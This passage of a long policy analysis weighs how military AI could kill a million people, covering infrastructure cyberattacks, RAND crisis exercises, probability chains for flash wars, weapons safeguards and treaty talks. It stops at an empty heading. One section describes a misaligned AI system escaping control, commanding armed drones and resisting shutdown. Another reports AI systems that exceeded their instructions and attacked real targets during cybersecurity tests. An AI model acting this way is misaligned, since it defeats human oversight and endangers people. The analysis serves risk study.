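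That can be difficult for infrastructure operators, which may have to halt equipment to update it. But many attacks do not depend on new flaws. The agents used in Switzerland exploited weak passwords and known flaws, so better maintenance could have stopped them. AI may therefore help large technology companies more than it helps attackers, while leaving small utilities with old equipment worse off.

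### Why most outages end quickly

Infrastructure operators prepare for storms, fires and broken equipment, and many of these preparations also work against cyberattacks. Power grids have spare capacity, and towns store water. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

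Differences between systems also limit the damage. An attack designed for one electricity company may fail against another that uses different equipment. AI could weaken this protection because an agent, unlike NotPetya, could adapt its methods to each company. But even a very capable agent cannot stop an engineer from operating a switch that isn't connected to a computer.

Manual operation works only where the equipment allows it and enough trained people remain. Dubber and Lazar say infrastructure often lacks such backups because of their cost or because operators trust their existing security. They recommend separating networks so an intruder in one cannot reach the next, and keeping manual controls and offline records. These measures would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm, so they are worth having even if a catastrophic agent never appears.

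### RAND's simulated cyber crisis

An attack that killed few people could still start a war if a government blamed the wrong country. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. Current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack hit vehicles, robots, and power and water systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

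The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

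Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Players in all four exercises also wanted to shut down only selected machines, but doubted that the government could. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis.

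The exercises do not show how likely such an attack is. RAND chose both the death toll and the loss-of-control story, and four short discussions cannot predict what a real government would do. The dilemma over whom to blame is still realistic. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials attributed most of the widespread American technology failures in late 2026 to technical problems. During a confrontation over Taiwan, the president might have to respond before investigators could determine the cause.

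A war with China that began by mistake could kill a million people far sooner than a long blackout could, especially if the cyberattack had also disrupted nuclear command systems.

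## What would have to go wrong, and what would prevent it?

A cyberattack that investigators traced to the wrong country would kill a million people only if several other things also went wrong. The two governments would probably have to be in a crisis already, and at least one would have to choose war before anyone found the mistake. Each direct route to catastrophe needs its own mix of six conditions:

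1. Delegated authority: people let machines attack without approving each attack.
2. Scale: there are enough machines to kill a million people, or their actions can bring more destructive weapons into use.
3. Speed: events move faster than people can understand them and respond.
4. No recall: people cannot stop the machines once they have started.
5. Crisis: two major powers are already close to fighting.
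6. Leaders who escalate: somebody in power orders mass killing or widens a conflict.

In the table, "helps" means a condition makes a route more likely but is not essential to it. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Route | Delegated authority | Scale | Speed | No recall | Crisis | Leaders who escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing with autonomous weapons | Needed | Needed | Helps | No | No | Needed |
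| Flash war that becomes a general war | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Nuclear launch after a false warning or bad advice | No | Needed | Helps | No | Helps | Needed |
| Nuclear launch by a state that fears losing its missiles | No | Needed | Helps | No | Needed | Needed |
| Cyberattack that cuts off power and water for months | Needed | Needed | Helps | Helps | No | No |
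| War over a cyberattack blamed on the wrong country | Helps | Needed | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |

Every route needs scale, which existing nuclear arsenals already provide for some. Neither nuclear route requires anyone to let a machine attack on its own, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would leave both mostly in place. A flash war needs all six conditions, so removing any one would prevent it. A government that wants to kill its own citizens needs only three of them, and a hotline to a rival would not restrain it.

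### A chain of probabilities

One way to estimate the risk of a flash war is to give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The chain below starts with what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement, a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target (2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). All the numbers are invented.

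| Step | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Crises between major powers in which both deploy automated forces | 0.5 a year |
| Chance of an unintended engagement in such a crisis | 0.1 |
| Chance that people do not halt the fighting before it spreads | 0.2 |
| Chance that it then becomes a general war | 0.05 |
| Chance that the war passes the threshold for a global catastrophe | 0.5 |

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000 a year

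Over 50 years, that adds up to a chance of about 1.2%. If faster weapons raised the third probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 and the 50-year risk would be nearly 5%.

Halving the probability of any step in the chain halves the probability of catastrophe. A government should therefore start with the step it can make less likely at the lowest cost, even if another step is more frightening.

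Autonomy accounts for only part of the risk, because human crews also shoot at the wrong targets. If crewed forces in the same crises caused half as many unintended engagements, and people failed to halt half as large a share of them, the risk without autonomy would be 1 in 16,000 a year, and autonomy would add about 1 in 5,300.

### What the chain hides

The result looks more precise than it is. If each of the five numbers could be half or twice as high, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in 128,000 to 1 in 125.

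Multiplying averages also hides the links between conditions. In a tense crisis, commanders send out more armed machines and loosen the rules for firing. The same tension makes it harder to halt the fighting and easier for leaders to believe that an accident was an attack. Suppose half of all crises are mild and half are tense, and the averages stay as they were:

| Chance (illustration) | Mild crisis | Tense crisis | Average |
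|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| People do not halt it | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| It becomes a general war | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Calculating the risk separately for the two kinds of crisis gives a yearly total of about 1 in 1,400, almost three times the original figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tense crises, so a safeguard that works only in calm periods would reduce it very little.

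The chain also covers only one path, leaving out deliberate strikes that provoke a stronger response than the attacker expected, false nuclear warnings, cyberattacks and genocide. If those together had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total risk would be three times the chain's result, however carefully each step had been estimated.

### When does autonomy cost more lives than it saves?

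Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that losing a machine is better than losing a soldier. Anthony Aguirre, whose cost estimate for drone attacks appears above, has weighed that benefit against the danger of nuclear war.

His premises compare one war fought in two ways. If people fight it, N of them die, and there is some chance that this war or a related one leads to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines fight it, those N people live, but the chance of nuclear war may be different. In expected deaths:

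extra deaths from autonomy = (rise in the chance of nuclear war × M) − N

Autonomy therefore increases expected deaths if it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than N/M. If the conventional war would kill 50,000 soldiers and the nuclear war a billion people, the break-even point is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the nuclear war would kill ten million people instead, it is 1 in 200.

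Aguirre printed a different formula, which multiplies the rise in the chance of nuclear war by M − N. That formula does not follow from his premises, and it implies that any rise, however small, increases total deaths. For a rise of 1 in 100,000, it gives about 10,000 extra deaths, whereas his premises give 40,000 fewer, because 50,000 soldiers survive and the expected nuclear deaths are only 10,000. His broader point still holds, because the break-even rise of 1 in 20,000 is very small.

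The answer also depends on how many lives autonomy saves. If machines replaced only a fifth of the soldiers who would have died, the break-even point would fall to 1 in 100,000. But if autonomy saved 20,000 lives a year in wars worldwide for 30 years, or 600,000 in total, the chance of nuclear war over that period would have to rise by about 1 in 1,700 to cancel out the lives saved.

Autonomy might not even raise the chance of nuclear war. Lin-Greenberg's players were much more restrained after losing a drone than after losing a crew. If real leaders behave the same way, autonomy could save lives both by replacing soldiers and by making nuclear war less likely. In RAND's game, however, fast machines led to inadvertent escalation. Neither experiment could detect a change as small as 1 in 20,000. The test is a good reason not to count soldiers' lives alone, but a government can't use it to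 decide whether to buy the weapons.

A government may also apply the test unfairly, because it sees its own soldiers come home, while many of the people who would die in a nuclear war live in other countries.

### Which safeguards address which conditions?

| Safeguard | Condition it weakens | Does it exist? | Who opposes it, or why | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and targets | Delegated authority, no recall | In American policy, but in no treaty on autonomous weapons | The United States and Russia resist binding limits | Rarely before an attack, sometimes afterwards |
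| Human approval of each attack | Delegated authority, speed | Common in practice, but not a general legal duty | Armies that face jamming or faster enemies | No, because the weapon looks the same either way |
| Testing | Delegated authority, by making mistakes rarer | Required in American policy | Officials who want faster deployment | Only if the owner shares its results |
| Circuit breakers | Speed, no recall | No known agreement between rival armies | Commanders may fear attack during a pause | Partly, by watching how forces behave |
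| Hotlines | Crisis, leaders who escalate | Yes, between several pairs of rivals | Few oppose them, but some calls go unanswered | Yes, by calling |
| AI companies' limits on military use | Delegated authority | At some companies | The Pentagon | No, and even the company may not see how its model is used |

Limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a drone searches farmland for military trucks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and the farmland has one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres. If the drone searches 1,000 square kilometres without finding a real target, it passes 500 civilian vehicles and has a 39% chance of attacking one. If it searches only 20 square kilometres, it passes ten and the chance is 1%. A short time limit also reduces the danger from a drone that nobody can recall.

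Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). A ban on targeting people would let ships keep their anti-missile guns while outlawing the weapons best suited to mass killing. But an army could retrain truck-recognition software to recognise people, and a government planning genocide would probably ignore the ban.

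Human approval adds little protection when the officer giving it relies on the same faulty record used to select the target. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility. The data was reportedly out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### How much can testing prove?

Testing finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. A weapon that makes a mistake once in 1,000 encounters has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 tests without an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million error-free encounters. They could run that many in simulation, but the result would depend on whether the simulated enemy, weather and civilians resembled the real ones.

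Institutions also limit testing. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require autonomous weapons to work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's operational test office would check this, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also proposed a register of failures and near misses, which could be especially valuable because near misses happen more often than disasters and reveal some of the same faults.

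### Circuit breakers and hotlines

Two rival armies could each build a market-style pause into their own weapons, although nobody can impose one on both. For example, South could program its boats to require human approval for every further attack after three exchanges of fire. In the earlier model, with a multiple of 1.2 on both sides, three rounds roughly triple the starting force, while ten multiply it by 38.

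North could learn the rule and attack during the pause. South could reduce this danger by letting its boats continue to shoot down incoming missiles. Its officers could also approve attacks during the pause, so the boats could still attack, though more slowly. Some commanders would still reject the idea, because the slower side may lose the battle.

A pause is useful only if leaders use it, for example to call the other government. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, but a government can choose not to answer. China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Leaders who do talk would be more likely to believe each other about a software fault if they had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as a boat's position and the time of its first shot.

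### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for realistic testing and for weapons that complete their attacks within the time and area their commanders intend, but it sets no maximum time or area. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets.

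The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. A ship's crew facing a missile does need different rules from a drone unit hunting trucks, but such a flexible standard makes it hard to tell when someone has broken it.

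The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when the temptation to take risks is greatest. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Either the United States was not developing such weapons, or it was classifying them in ways that avoided the requirement.

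On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that would speed up deployment, shorten testing or leave commanders less able to exercise judgment.

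A defence official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That is misleading because the directive covers autonomous weapons. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the update. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of people into law.

The Senate committee's draft would do some of this. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record why it selected a target. It would also turn into law American officials' promise not to use AI to decide on a nuclear launch. A separate bill proposed to stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft would not. Liang reported that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the rules, and that the House version gave the Pentagon more freedom.

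Written rules do not guarantee compliance. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The directive also has a gap in how it covers software that combines sensor data and selects targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a military could apply strict rules to a drone and much looser ones to the program that tells thousands of drones where to go.

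### Can AI companies refuse?

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In his June memorandum, Trump also directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

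The government has a reasonable case, because a company that could switch off a model during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without being answerable to voters, and an enemy might find a way to use the same switch. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is unreliable in combat. Requiring the developer to report such faults to a military tester with the authority to halt deployment would address both concerns, provided the tester was independent of the commanders who wanted the weapon.

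Company limits would affect only some of the danger. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped American forces organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons does not cover that kind of support. Russia's use of cheap computer modules suggests that small drones don't need a leading company's model. A company's refusal is most likely to matter where a military wants the most capable models, for example to advise commanders or run cyberattacks, though a competitor may accept the contract.

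### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the states have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

Most governments at the conference wanted a stronger mandate. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. They proposed 25 days of talks and a draft treaty text in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The weaker mandate followed an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections, according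 to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which also draws on the Guardian.

The United States prefers voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls in line with the laws of war. Russia argues that those laws already govern autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

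Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, but it does much less to prevent escalation. In the battle in the strait, nearly every shot hit a military target and might have been lawful self-defence, yet the exchange still brought two countries close to war. A new treaty that only restated the duty to protect civilians would have the same weakness. To limit escalation, a treaty would need to restrict where armed machines may patrol in a crisis, or what they may do after the first shot.

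The text may also not cover several routes, because the experts' September description of autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support systems. In 2028, any state could again block a binding agreement. Supporters could then negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would be the most important members of one meant to prevent war between major powers.

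### Could anyone check?

Arms control works best when inspectors can measure something. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts built a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable tool exists for AI, and researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince experts on both sides that it is safe. Even if they could, the owner might install different software an hour after the inspectors left.

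A treaty without inspections can still influence armies, but it will do little to reassure a government that fears a particular rival. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

Physical limits are easier to check than software. Inspectors could count armed drones or see whether they carry radios, although a radio would not prove that anyone was using it. Records of how a weapon selected its targets could help after an incident, if the other side trusted that nobody had altered them.

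Governments can also use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed cuts in weapons. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. North and South could make a similar agreement to keep their armed, uncrewed boats ten kilometres apart. Neither would have to show the other its software, and both could check the distance on radar every night.

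## How does the direct route compare with indirect ones?

Keeping armed boats ten kilometres apart would make a battle in the strait less likely. It would not stop North and South from rushing untested AI into the rest of their armed forces, or stop a general in either country from using robot troops to overthrow the government. Those are indirect routes to catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues generally that discussions of existential risk should include existing AI systems as well as hypothetical superhuman ones.

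Military AI could lead indirectly to catastrophe by making wars politically easier to wage, by weakening AI safety, by helping a small group seize power, or by arming an AI system that has escaped control. The direct route is better supported by evidence, but the indirect ones probably account for more of the existential risk. That judgment depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is.

### Wars that cost the attacker fewer soldiers

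Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons would make the world less stable even if they complied with basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than human soldiers would. They reason that a government that loses few soldiers faces less political backlash for starting a war.

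When a strong country uses autonomous weapons to attack a weak one, it loses fewer troops and so faces less opposition at home. The weaker country can no longer deter the attacker by killing its soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equally strong countries, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more low-intensity clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. Better software would not solve the problem, because more capable machines replace more soldiers.

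Saving soldiers also does little for the people on the other side. Suppose a war kills 2,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 8,000 other people. If machines save 1,800 of those soldiers, the death toll falls from 10,000 to 8,200, and a 22% rise in the number of such wars would cancel the gain.

Lin-Greenberg's wargame supports the idea that leaders care much more about losing people than losing machines. American drone strikes in Pakistan also fit this idea. The United States carried out hundreds of them from 2004 onwards, and it is hard to imagine Congress tolerating hundreds of raids there by ground troops. But Russia has lost enormous numbers of soldiers in Ukraine without ending its invasion, so soldiers' deaths don't restrain every government. Drones can also increase an attacker's losses. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that cheap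 drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults in Ukraine.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from more small wars to a war that kills millions. The remedy Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose is also awkward, because keeping a significant number of people on the battlefield would require governments to risk soldiers they could have kept at home.

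### A race that weakens AI safety

In January 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". His memo added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In AI research, alignment means making a system's aims match those its operators intended. Hegseth may have meant something looser, since the surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and cycle times.

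His attitude to testing is clearer. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", and that "we are blowing up these barriers". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by whether the technology is reliable.

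*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that states in a military AI race may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat. This can happen even if both governments are thinking clearly. Suppose each counts defeat as a loss of 100 points and an AI disaster that hits everybody as a loss of 500. If one government cuts safety work, its chance of defeat falls by 20 percentage points, which lowers its expected loss by 20 points. The chance of disaster rises by two percentage points, which raises its expected loss by only 10. So it cuts safety work, and its rival does the same. The effects on each side's chance of defeat cancel out, but the chance of disaster has risen by four percentage points, which leaves each government 20 points worse off than if neither had cut.

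This pressure becomes an indirect route to catastrophe only if it reaches the companies that build the most capable AI. Armed forces might reward whichever company delivers first, the companies might then shorten their safety work, and years later one of their civilian systems might escape control. Hegseth's statements are good evidence of pressure inside the Pentagon, but they don't show that any company has done less safety work as a result. Commercial competition already pushes companies to move fast, and military demand may add only a little to that pressure.

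It is also uncertain whether safety slows anyone down much. Kempkey and colleagues note that researchers might find ways to align AI systems without losing much performance, and that commanders might be more cautious in wartime because an unreliable system could lose them the war. They also report that Scharre objects to the phrase "AI arms race". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military AI spending has grown far more slowly than spending does in real arms races.

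Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect a different kind of damage, in which governments treat AI research as a military secret, censor publications and discourage international collaboration. Such secrecy could slow the spread of dangerous techniques, but it would also make it harder for safety researchers in rival countries to check one another's work.

### Armies that need few people

Anyone who wants to seize power with human troops has to persuade many people to take part or stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons used in place of troops would carry out any order that came with the right codes.

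If a plot needs ten unit commanders, and each has a 70% chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do is about 3%. If autonomous forces reduce the number needed to two, the chance rises to 49%. These figures assume that commanders choose independently, and real commanders watch what the others do. But a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to organise and keep secret.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues briefly warn that replacing ground troops with autonomous weapons threatens representative government unless there are safeguards against tyrannical use and sabotage. Scharre is also concerned about replacing soldiers, because human soldiers may refuse to fire on civilians. But a seizure of power need not involve mass killing, since few people may die if almost nobody can resist.

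Such a regime could be called an existential risk because it might never end. Dictatorships often fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, so one that needed neither might survive indefinitely, even if it were unpopular. But a permanent dictatorship in one country would leave the rest of humanity free. To destroy humanity's prospects, it would have to spread across most of the world or frighten other governments into copying it, and those governments would have their own armies to resist it.

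No coup is known to have relied on autonomous weapons, and today's armies still need large numbers of people to repair, supply and direct their machines. There is very little direct evidence for this route, but a country could guard against it fairly easily and without an agreement with any rival. For example, it could require two separate institutions, each with its own codes, to approve any use of autonomous forces at home.

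### Weapons for a system that has escaped control

A misaligned AI system that runs only on a server has to act through computer networks or by persuading people. If it commanded armed drones, it could use force directly.

Kempkey and colleagues describe how a war might make an attack by a misaligned AI system more likely. An army under pressure deploys a system before anyone discovers that it is misaligned. Because the army is short of staff, it gives the system access to secret information, authority to issue commands and permission to act without approval. In the confusion of war, nobody notices the problem in time. Outside observers may not hear about an attack by the system, or may blame a rebel group for it. Even if they identify the cause, they may be unable to safely reach the system's computers and shut them down.

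Some evidence supports the first part of this story. Kempkey and colleagues cite security incidents that the British government's AI Security Institute and OpenAI reported in July 2026, and several AI systems attacked real targets that year while taking cybersecurity tests. These incidents show that systems can exceed their instructions, but not that a system would try to keep control of an army.

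Most of today's autonomous weapons are also poor candidates for directly causing a catastrophe. The software in a Molniya drone recognises shapes and steers, and has no wider aims that could go wrong. The danger would come from a general AI system that plans operations and directs many weapons at once.

A very capable system might not need an army to give it weapons, because it could hack into them or gain power through money and persuasion. A weak one would lose a fight even if it had some drones. Being given weapons would therefore make the most difference to a system in between, which could resist a shutdown but couldn't take over without help. How much risk this adds depends on how long AI systems stay in that range, which nobody knows.

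### Do smaller wars matter as much as great-power wars?

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars are much less important or come within a factor of ten in importance. Their category of smaller wars includes civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states and wars in which a great power fights a weaker opponent. They examine three hypotheses: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from loss of control.

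For the first hypothesis, they multiply four quantities, which in plain words are:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share of escalations that people manage to defuse)

The left-hand side of the formula is labelled as the probability of great-power war given a smaller war. But because the formula includes the rate of smaller wars, it gives the expected number of great-power wars a year. Suppose there are five relevant wars a year, a fifth draw in rival great powers, a tenth of those escalate, and people defuse 95% of the escalations. The result is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one great-power war every 200 years. A small decline in crisis management, from 95% defused to 90%, would double the rate to one every 100 years.

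Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers into the formula, and the historical figures they collect show how hard that would be. Studies of alliances find that states honour 23 to 30% of all treaty obligations but about 75% of specific military commitments, so the second quantity could vary threefold depending on what counts as a promise.

The most important objection is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that people managed a high level of danger, sometimes barely. Between 1977 and 1984, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. Leaders usually had hours to decide, had channels for talking to each other, and could keep some distance from the groups they armed. AI could weaken each of these protections, though it could also improve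 early warning.

The fact that no proxy war has led to a superpower war does not rule out a substantial risk from each one. If there had been 40 proxy wars, each with a 7% chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. The count also depends on which countries are considered great powers. If China was one during the Korean War, the count is not zero, because American and Chinese troops fought each other directly in that war, which killed more than a million people.

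Smaller wars can also speed up the spread of military AI. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a community that shares battlefield lessons from Ukraine. They report that China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. They are almost certain that such wars spread the technology, but consider it an open question whether this makes great-power war more likely.

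They think smaller wars are likely to increase the expected harm from terrorism, mainly because fighters pick up practical skills in war zones that a chatbot can't teach, and because AI makes attacks easier to plan. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. So far, though, fighters have passed on human skills rather than knowledge of AI, and the attacks have been far from catastrophic.

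They decline to put loss of control into a formula because it lies mostly in the future, there is little history to learn from, and any numbers would give "false precision". The risk also depends on whether the parties to smaller wars can get highly capable AI. They conclude only that researchers shouldn't assume smaller wars matter much less than great-power war. They can't compare the two because they never estimate the risk from great-power war.

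### Six ways AI could cause a major war, and why it might not

Sceptics think the restraints that have prevented great-power war will keep working. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight catch many mistakes.

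The table applies this reasoning to each hypothesis and adds some more specific objections.

| How AI could lead to war | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| A state gains a large military or economic advantage and sees a chance to attack | A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate |
| A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage | It would risk nuclear war now to avoid a danger that may never come |
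| War costs fewer lives and less money, so leaders are readier to start one | The savings are small beside the cost of nuclear retaliation |
| AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders attack another country to deflect the anger | Leaders have safer distractions, and losing a war could bring them down |
| An AI system attacks by accident or escapes control | Leaders who do not want a war usually find a way out |
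| AI gives leaders false or very hawkish advice | Other advisers and institutions can challenge it |

The argument relies heavily on nuclear deterrence, so it is weaker for wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a bomb, and a government might do the same to a rival's data centres. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines in more detail whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of human-level AI or to deny them to a rival.

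The hypotheses could also reinforce one another. A government that already fears falling behind is more likely to believe hawkish advice and less likely to accept that an attack was an accident.

RAND's researchers and Kempkey and colleagues agree on most of the history but disagree about whether AI will leave the old restraints in place. The sceptics are probably right if leaders still have hours to think and confidence in their own retaliatory forces, but the record since 1945 is a much poorer guide if AI takes away either the time or the confidence.

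AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is reassuring about AI's part in a nuclear war, at least for the near future. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, disagree, but the danger they describe still depends on human decisions. They fear that current systems will amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

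### What do experts expect?

In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which people lose control or influence to AI systems. The median for a war worsened by AI was between 10 and 12.5%.

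The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70% or more, and the typical respondent reported low confidence. People who work on AI safety may also worry more than others about takeover. Because the survey covered only existential catastrophes, it doesn't show which route is more likely to kill a million people.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that question. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could see one another's reasons and change their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

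| Risk in the survey | Closest route | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Direct | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | A race that weakens AI safety | 17% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | A small group seizes power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Loss of control | About 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks have the highest figure in both columns, and 27% of the experts named them among their top three concerns, more than any other risk. But the differences are small, and in the business-as-usual estimates the uncertainty ranges overlap, at 15 to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12 to 25% for power centralisation.

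The survey's 21% estimate for a catastrophe within five years covers more than events that kill a million people. An event also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack about seven times as costly as NotPetya and WannaCry combined could qualify without killing anyone. The weapons category also includes biological and chemical weapons designed with the help of AI. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

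The drop for competitive dynamics suggests that experts think practical efforts could more than halve the danger from a race. The drop is smaller for power centralisation, which one expert called perhaps the most stubborn risk because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

### Comparing the routes

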